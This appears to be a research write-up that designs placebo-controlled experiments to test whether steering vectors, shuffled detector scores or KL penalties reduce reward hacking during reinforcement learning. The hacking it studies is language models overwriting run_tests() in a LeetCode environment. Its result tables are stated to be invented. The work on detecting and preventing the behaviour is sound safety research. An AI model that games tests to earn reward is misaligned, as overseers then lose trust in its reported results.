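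Rounding errors could make the scores differ slightly. At $\alpha = 2$, any positive $z$, however small, lowers the multiplier from 1 to about 0, so the multiplicative version would remove rewards at random, as a placebo would. The additive version would subtract almost nothing and leave hacking unchanged. But it reduced hacking from 99.9% to 64.8%, which makes the literal reading unlikely. The program probably uses the last token of the prompt and answer together, which would match how Wu and Tang built the direction from the last token of complete sentences. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this in the code first.

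### Controls for the shortcut direction

Wu and Tang compared the shortcut direction with directions for verbosity, formality and code style, but only as detectors. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that isn't a hack, was 97% for the shortcut direction and 51% to 57% for the others. Guessing would give 50%. None of the reported training runs used these control directions. The comparison therefore shows that the shortcut score contains information about hacking, but it doesn't show that the fall in hacking during training depends on that information.

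Even the 97% figure may not hold during training. The average shortcut score rose during training as hacking spread. If the AUC pools answers from different steps, a late hack could outscore an early honest answer just because it came later. Advantage Modification compares answers to the same prompt at the same step, so the AUC within each such group is the relevant measure.

Training with the control directions would be simple, because standardising the scores already matches the size of the intervention. Any direction whose scores vary enough within a group produces values of $z$ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The control directions might still have effects of their own, such as favouring shorter answers. Shuffling the real scores avoids this.

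### The shuffled-score run

A shuffled-score run uses the same model, problems, number of steps and $\alpha$ as the real one. At each step:

1. The program calculates the real shortcut score of every answer and standardises the scores within each group.
2. It randomly reassigns the standardised scores among the answers in the same group, with a new shuffle each time.
3. It changes the rewards with the usual formula and updates the model.

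The shuffle has to stay within each group because GRPO compares answers only within groups. Each group still has the same scores, but they no longer depend on which answers are hacks.

Shuffled scores would still weaken learning considerably. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the multiplier at $\alpha = 2$ averages about 0.33, so the average gap between passing and failing shrinks from 3.0 to about 1.0. The random multipliers also add noise, and the average advantage of passing over failing drops to about 27% of its usual size when half the answers pass and about 33% when a tenth pass. The real method probably weakens learning by a similar amount in groups without hacks.

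A slowdown of that size probably doesn't explain the whole result. In the untreated runs, successful hacking began to take over at around step 25 of 200. At 27% of the speed, it would begin at around step 93, leaving more than 100 steps for it to spread. This estimate is crude, because training speed doesn't simply follow the average advantage, and noise might delay a rare behaviour more than a common one. The shuffled run would measure the slowdown's effect directly.

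If the shuffled runs of Phi-4-mini ended at 90% hacking, only about 10 points of the 75-point fall would be generic. If they ended at 40%, about 60 points would be generic. The researcher should also record the programming score throughout and extend both kinds of run well past step 200, in case the shuffled scores only delay the hack.

The same method works for a yes-or-no detector if the program copies the number of flags in each step from the real run and assigns them to answers at random. Standardisation doesn't fix the number of flags, so without this change a placebo model that starts to hack would set off more flags than the treated model did.

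## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most experiments that compare steering with placebo directions use supervised fine-tuning. *From Rebound to Remedy* used reinforcement learning with a loophole and removed a shortcut direction while the model wrote its answers, but it did not train a model with a placebo direction. An experiment could fill this gap by adding a hacking vector during GRPO in the LeetCode environment, where a model can overwrite `run_tests()`. It would test whether any fall in hacking comes from the vector's direction, from adding any vector of that size, from slower learning, or from the model learning to associate the hack with the vector.

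### The set-up

The experiment can reuse most settings from *Steering RL Training*: Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, a rank-32 adapter, a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and 256 answers per step. Each run lasts 400 steps, as in the later study by Wong and colleagues.

The hacking vector $v$ is the starting model's mean activation on hacks minus its mean activation on honest solutions. The starting model almost never hacks, so the hacks have to come from models that have already learned to. *Steering RL Training* collected examples for its probe in this way and varied the name of the evaluation function so that the probe couldn't just detect the words `run_tests`. The examples used to compute $v$ need to vary the name for the same reason.

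Meek and colleagues instead optimised a vector on 108 examples from 13 attempts at a task. A random direction would be a weak placebo for such a vector, because optimisation selects directions that change behaviour strongly. The placebo should be a vector optimised in the same way but with shuffled labels.

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) writes $\pi_\theta^{v}$ for a model with $v$ added at one layer for every token, and $\pi_\theta$ for the same model without it. In the main version of the experiment, the steered model writes the answers and also learns from them:

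$$y_i \sim \pi_\theta^{v}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^{v}(y_i \mid x).$$

The program then tests $\pi_\theta$. A researcher could also generate the responses with the unsteered model and add the vector only during the update. That is a different treatment, so it needs its own placebo runs.

The environment's small KL penalty could distort the comparison. If the reference model lacks the vector, any weight change that cancels the vector's effect lowers the penalty, whatever the rewards are. The program should therefore add the same vector to the reference model.

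The experiment also needs a harmless habit that the model learns from the same data. For example, an answer could earn a bonus of 0.5 for defining an extra function, `describe()`, that returns a one-sentence summary of the solution. The habit should be about as rare before training as attempts to hack, so the researcher should measure several candidates and choose one that matches. Slower learning would delay the habit, and a vector that makes the model reluctant to write unusual code would suppress it. A pilot run should confirm that untreated models still hack when the bonus is available.

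### The runs

| Run | What differs from the untreated run | What it holds fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | Problems, rewards, number of steps | How often ordinary training leads to hacking |
| Loophole-free | The model can't overwrite the tests | Problems, number of steps | What the model learns when it can't hack |
| Target vector | Adds the hacking vector | Problems, rewards, number of steps | Whether the treatment works |
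| Random vector | Adds a random direction | The target vector's length, layer and strength | Whether any push works |
| Unrelated trait vector | Adds a vector for formality, verbosity or sycophancy | Length, layer, strength and method of construction | Whether any meaningful direction works |
| Reversed vector | Subtracts the hacking vector | Length, layer, strength and axis | Whether the sign matters |
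| Slowed learning | Uses a lower learning rate | The target run's early learning speed | Whether slower learning is enough |
| Tuned KL penalty | Uses a stronger KL penalty | The amount of tuning | Whether a simpler method works as well |

Each random-vector run should use a new direction, so that the results don't depend on a single draw. The unrelated-trait runs should likewise divide their seeds among the three traits. A KL penalty is probably a stronger competitor here than gradient regularisation, because the hack is rare before training and probably not fragile.

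All runs with the same seed number should share the same initial adapter and order of problems. Problem order shifted the onset of hacking in the *SimHack* experiments, so sharing it prevents one treatment from getting easier orders than another.

### What to measure

Every 20 steps, the program removes the intervention and tests the model on problems outside the training set. It records:

- the hacking rate with the loophole open, counting both strict hacks and all attempts to overwrite the tests;
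- accuracy with the loophole closed;
- the share of answers with the harmless habit;
- the KL divergence from the starting model on prompts without the loophole;
- the length of each weight update and the total distance from the starting weights.

The program also logs how often the model hacks during training, when the vector is in place, and how much rewards vary within each group of answers. These records show whether the vector made nearly every answer a hack, leaving little difference in reward for GRPO to train on.

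A run counts as hacked if more than 20% of its answers at the end of training are strict hacks. This threshold suits the environment because most treated runs in *Steering RL Training* either avoided hacking or ended with hacking rates of 40% to 60%. The researcher should also plot the hacking rate throughout training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, hacking fell for a while and then rebounded, so a run that stopped during the fall could look like a success.

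The program runs two further tests at the end of training. One restores each intervention and adds the same vector to the loophole-free model for comparison. If, with the vector present, target-vector models hack in 60% of answers and loophole-free models in 55%, only 5 points come from training on the loophole. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the target-vector models have learned to hack but do so mainly when the vector is present.

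The other test trains the models for another 200 steps with the loophole open and no intervention. The loophole-free models are again the comparison, because they know the task but have never practised the hack. If both they and the target-vector models start hacking after about 80 steps, the vector has left no lasting resistance. If the target-vector models start much earlier, that would suggest they had already learned part of the hack. If they start much later, that would suggest the protection lasts after the vector is removed.

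### Fair tuning

Testing many strengths of the hacking vector but only one strength of each alternative biases the comparison towards the hacking vector. Suppose the vector does nothing and one untreated run in ten avoids hacking by luck. With one run at each of four strengths, the chance that at least one looks successful is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. With twelve strengths, it is 72%.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend giving every method the same number of settings, then testing the chosen setting with new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) adds that reporting tuning seeds for a new method and test seeds for its baselines is unfair. The LeetCode environment has 992 training problems and 113 test problems, so a suitable division is:

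1. Set aside 50 training problems for building the vectors and 100 for tuning, which leaves 842 for training.
2. Try four strengths of each kind of vector, four learning rates and four KL weights, with three seeds per setting.
3. Discard settings that keep less than 80% of the accuracy gain of the loophole-free runs on the tuning problems. Among the rest, choose the one with the fewest hacked runs, and break ties by accuracy.
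4. Train the final models with new seeds, and use the 113 test problems only once.

The slowed run is an exception to the selection rule because it is meant to match the target run's speed. Its learning rate should be the one at which the harmless habit and early accuracy rise as fast as they do in the target run.

The researcher should tune the random, unrelated and reversed vectors with the same search used for the target vector. If the search selects a different strength for one of them, the researcher should run that vector at both strengths. The run at the target's strength tests whether any vector of that size works, and the run at the vector's own best strength tests whether any vector would work after equal tuning. If no setting keeps enough accuracy, the researcher should run the vector only at the target's strength.

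The tuning scores should also be based on enough answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Sampling ten answers to each of the 100 tuning problems gives 1,000 answers per run.

Patterson and colleagues point out that even this procedure can choose a poor setting by chance, and the final runs would not reveal the mistake. They also warn that researchers understand their own method better than its competitors, and suggest accepting a small advantage for the baselines. So if the best KL weight is the largest one tested, the researcher should try larger ones.

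### Three clear results

The results in the following tables are invented. Each treatment has twelve runs, and the models solve 12% of the test problems before training, about the same as in *Steering RL Training*. A dash means fewer than half of the runs hacked. Suppose first that the vector's direction accounts for the fall in hacking.

| Run | Hacked by step 400 | Hacked by step 800 | Median onset | Habit reaches 50% | Accuracy at step 400 |
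|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | step 90 | step 60 | 15% |
| Loophole-free | 0 | 0 | – | step 60 | 22% |
| Tuned KL penalty | 3 | 4 | – | step 75 | 20% |
| Target vector | 1 | 1 | – | step 65 | 21% |
| Random vector | 12 | 12 | step 95 | step 65 | 15% |
| Unrelated trait vector | 11 | 12 | step 100 | step 65 | 15% |
| Reversed vector | 12 | 12 | step 50 | step 60 | 14% |
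| Slowed learning | 12 | 12 | step 100 | step 65 | 15% |

The target run learns the habit almost as fast as the untreated run, and a model slowed to the same speed still hacks. Neither placebo prevents hacking. The KL penalty reduces hacking nearly as much as the target vector does, so a developer might still prefer the penalty even though the vector's effect depends on its direction.

Untreated models already hack in every run, so the reversed vector can show its effect only by making hacking start earlier. Its result is also harder to interpret in GRPO than in supervised fine-tuning, because subtracting a hacking vector while the model writes leaves fewer hacks to reinforce, which could delay hacking even if the mechanism is specific. An earlier onset, as in this table, is therefore strong evidence for a specific effect, but a later onset would not be strong evidence against it.

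If adding any vector of that size keeps the model from hacking, the lower rows change. The first three rows are the same in every example because they involve no vector.

| Run | Hacked by step 400 | Hacked by step 800 | Median onset | Habit reaches 50% | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target vector | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | – | step 65 | 21% |
| Random vector | 1 | 2 | – | step 65 | 21% |
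| Unrelated trait vector | 2 | 2 | – | step 70 | 20% |
| Reversed vector | 1 | 1 | – | step 65 | 21% |
| Slowed learning | 12 | 12 | step 100 | step 65 | 15% |

The target row is the same as in the previous table, so a study that compared only target and untreated runs could not distinguish the two cases. Conditional learning could also produce these numbers, and the test with the vectors restored would distinguish it from generic regularisation.

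In the last of the clear cases, adding any vector makes the model learn at a fifth of its usual speed.

| Run | Hacked by step 400 | Hacked by step 800 | Median onset | Habit reaches 50% | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target vector | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | step 450 | step 300 | 20% |
| Random vector | 0 | 12 | step 470 | step 310 | 20% |
| Unrelated trait vector | 1 | 12 | step 430 | step 290 | 20% |
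| Reversed vector | 0 | 12 | step 460 | step 305 | 20% |
| Slowed learning | 0 | 12 | step 450 | step 300 | 20% |

With the target vector, the habit arrives five times as late as in the untreated run, and hacking starts five times as late too. At step 400, the vector therefore appears to have eliminated hacking while keeping most of the accuracy gain. If only the hacking vector slowed learning, the random-vector row would look like the untreated one, and a placebo comparison alone would wrongly suggest a specific defence. Comparing against the slowed run and training for longer would still reveal the delay.

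### A mixed result and the specific share

Real results will probably be less clear. In the next example, a random vector produces half of the reduction.

| Run | Hacked by step 400 | Hacked by step 800 | Habit reaches 50% | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | step 60 | 15% |
| Target vector | 0 | 0 | step 70 | 21% |
| Random vector | 6 | 6 | step 70 | 18% |
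| Unrelated trait vector | 7 | 7 | step 70 | 18% |
| Reversed vector | 11 | 12 | step 65 | 15% |
| Slowed learning | 12 | 12 | step 70 | 15% |

The specific share is the target's effect minus the placebo's, or $H_p-H_c$ in the earlier notation, where $H_p$ and $H_c$ are now the fractions of placebo and target runs that hack. Here it is 50 percentage points, half of the total reduction. With only twelve runs per treatment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 75 points, so the data support some specific effect but leave its size very uncertain.

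The specific share also depends on how strongly the environment encourages hacking. Suppose a push in any direction lowers a run's log-odds of hacking by 2, and a push in the correct direction lowers them by another 2. The next table applies these two effects to three environments.

| Untreated | Placebo | Target | Generic part | Specific part | Specific part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
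| 98% | 88% | 50% | 10 points | 38 points | 79% |
| 88% | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 38 points | 50% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% | 38 points | 10 points | 21% |

The vector works in the same way in every row, yet the specific share ranges from 21% to 79% of the total reduction, because the two effects add in log-odds but not in hacking rates. In other cases they may not add on any scale. A generic push and the correct direction might each be enough to prevent hacking, which would make the specific share zero even though the direction alone would have worked. Or each might be too weak alone and work only together, which would make the specific share equal the whole reduction. A study should therefore report all three hacking rates and avoid describing the specific share as a fixed property of the vector.

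### How many runs

Each run produces thousands of answers, but they all come from one model with one training history. *Steering RL Training* averaged the scores for each problem over three runs and ten answers per run, then used a paired t-test across problems, which treats the problem as the unit of analysis. If one of the three runs hacks in 45% of its answers and the others never hack, the average is 15%. No problem can have an average above 33%, so the standard error across 113 problems is at most 1.6 points, and the difference from zero will be highly significant. But a single run caused the whole difference, and the next three runs might all avoid hacking.

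For conclusions about a training method, the unit is the run, and the natural comparison is Fisher's exact test on the number of runs that hacked. If three of three untreated runs hack and none of three treated runs do, there are $\binom{6}{3}=20$ ways to distribute the three hacked runs among the six. Only one puts them all in the untreated group, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 and the two-sided one is 0.10. If two of three untreated runs hack and no treated run does, the one-sided p-value is

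$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.20.$$

A comparison of how many runs hack under each of two treatments needs at least four runs per treatment to reach the usual two-sided significance threshold of 0.05. With four, the difference is significant only if every run in one group hacks and none in the other does ($p = 0.03$).

Older work on reinforcement learning also shows that differences between small groups of runs can be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five and found that their learning curves differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, report a similar false alarm ($p = 0.031$) and recommend more runs than a power calculation suggests. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few in almost all cases, and say that even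 thirty are sometimes too few.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the study should detect. The next table gives the number of runs per treatment needed for about an 80% chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

| Placebo runs that hack | Target runs that hack | Runs per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 80% | 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 0% | 12 |
| 80% | 40% | about 28 |

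Twelve runs are enough for both a realistic specific effect and the mixed case above. With ten runs, the chance of detecting either falls to 62–64%. The researcher should also correct for the number of main comparisons. If the target vector has to outperform the random vector, the slowed run and the KL penalty, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/3, and detecting a difference between 80% and 20% takes about 17 runs.

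Similar results for the target and placebo do not prove that the specific effect is zero. In the generic example, one of twelve target runs and one of twelve random runs hacked by step 400, and the confidence interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. A small sample can also contain no examples of a rare failure. If the vector fails in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will fail, and zero failures in twelve runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

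Accuracy varies more smoothly, so a t-test is suitable. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per treatment. Estimates of $\sigma$ vary a lot. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models on programming problems by reinforcement learning, it was about 0.7 to 1 point for 7B models and less for 32B models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, differences between seeds exceeded the effect of every change it tested. It estimates that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per treatment, which implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 5 points. Twelve runs could then detect an accuracy loss of about 1.2 points in the first case but only about 6 points in the second. A study with a large $\sigma$ can't claim that a vector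 has no cost just because the difference in accuracy is not significant.

### Prompts, detectors and weight projections

The untreated, loophole-free, slowed and KL runs stay the same for other interventions. The placebos and the reversed run have to change.

| Intervention | In place of the random vector | In place of the unrelated trait vector | In place of the reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
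| Inoculation prompt | An irrelevant sentence of the same length and form | A request for a different unwanted behaviour | An instruction not to hack |
| Penalty from a detector | The same number of flags, shuffled within each step | A detector for another feature, such as long answers | A bonus for flagged answers |
| Projection of weight updates | A random subspace of equal rank, with equal step sizes | Directions learned from an unrelated task | Only the directions that the method normally discards |

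If the intervention is a prompt, the final test should use a third prompt that appeared in no training run. If a detector gives graded scores, the program should shuffle them within each group instead of within each step. With detectors and projections, there is nothing in the model's input or activations to restore, so the test that restores the intervention doesn't apply, but further training without the intervention is still useful.

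The reversed run is harder to compare across methods than the other runs. A bonus for flagged answers should encourage hacking if the detector works, but an instruction not to hack may itself prevent the model from finding the loophole. Training only along the discarded directions may prevent the model from learning anything.

### A smaller budget

*Steering RL Training* reports that an ordinary run of 200 steps took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Its runs with a probe took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs and cost around $60, which implies about $40 for an ordinary run. At that price, the 96 final runs and 72 tuning runs, each of 400 steps, would cost about $14,000 in total. Runs with no hacking by step 400 would be extended to step 800, which would add to this cost.

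A smaller study should keep the target and random vectors, with at least seven runs each. Four untreated runs can confirm that the environment still produces hacking, and three loophole-free runs can set the accuracy standard. These 21 runs cost about $1,700. Tuning only the two vectors, at four strengths with two seeds per strength, adds about $1,300. Extending the target runs to step 800 can test for uniform delay in place of the slowed runs, and restoring the vector at test time requires no training. A later study can add the unrelated trait vector, the reversed vector and the KL penalty, but without the KL runs a developer won't know whether a simpler method would work as well.

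Reducing the number of seeds instead would be a mistake. Eight treatments with three runs each would take 24 runs, slightly more than the 21 runs, and no comparison between two treatments could reach significance on the number of runs that show reward hacking.

The experiment could instead use the *Countdown-Code* environment, which needs less compute and calculates its true reward exactly from simple arithmetic. However, *Countdown-Code* trained eight models by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning them on examples, and only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. With any other model, the untreated runs might contain no hacking for a vector to reduce.

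*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs of only 320 answers each, compared with 102,400 in 400 steps of the LeetCode environment. From the main starting checkpoint, the share of hacks among the answers the verifier accepted rose in all five seeds, on average from 56.2% to 97.8%. Such runs are useful for checking that the steering code works and for finding a reasonable range of steering strengths. They can't replace the main experiment, because hacks make up about 39% of all answers at the start and outnumber the correct ones. This puts a KL penalty at a disadvantage and means the onset of hacking can't be measured.
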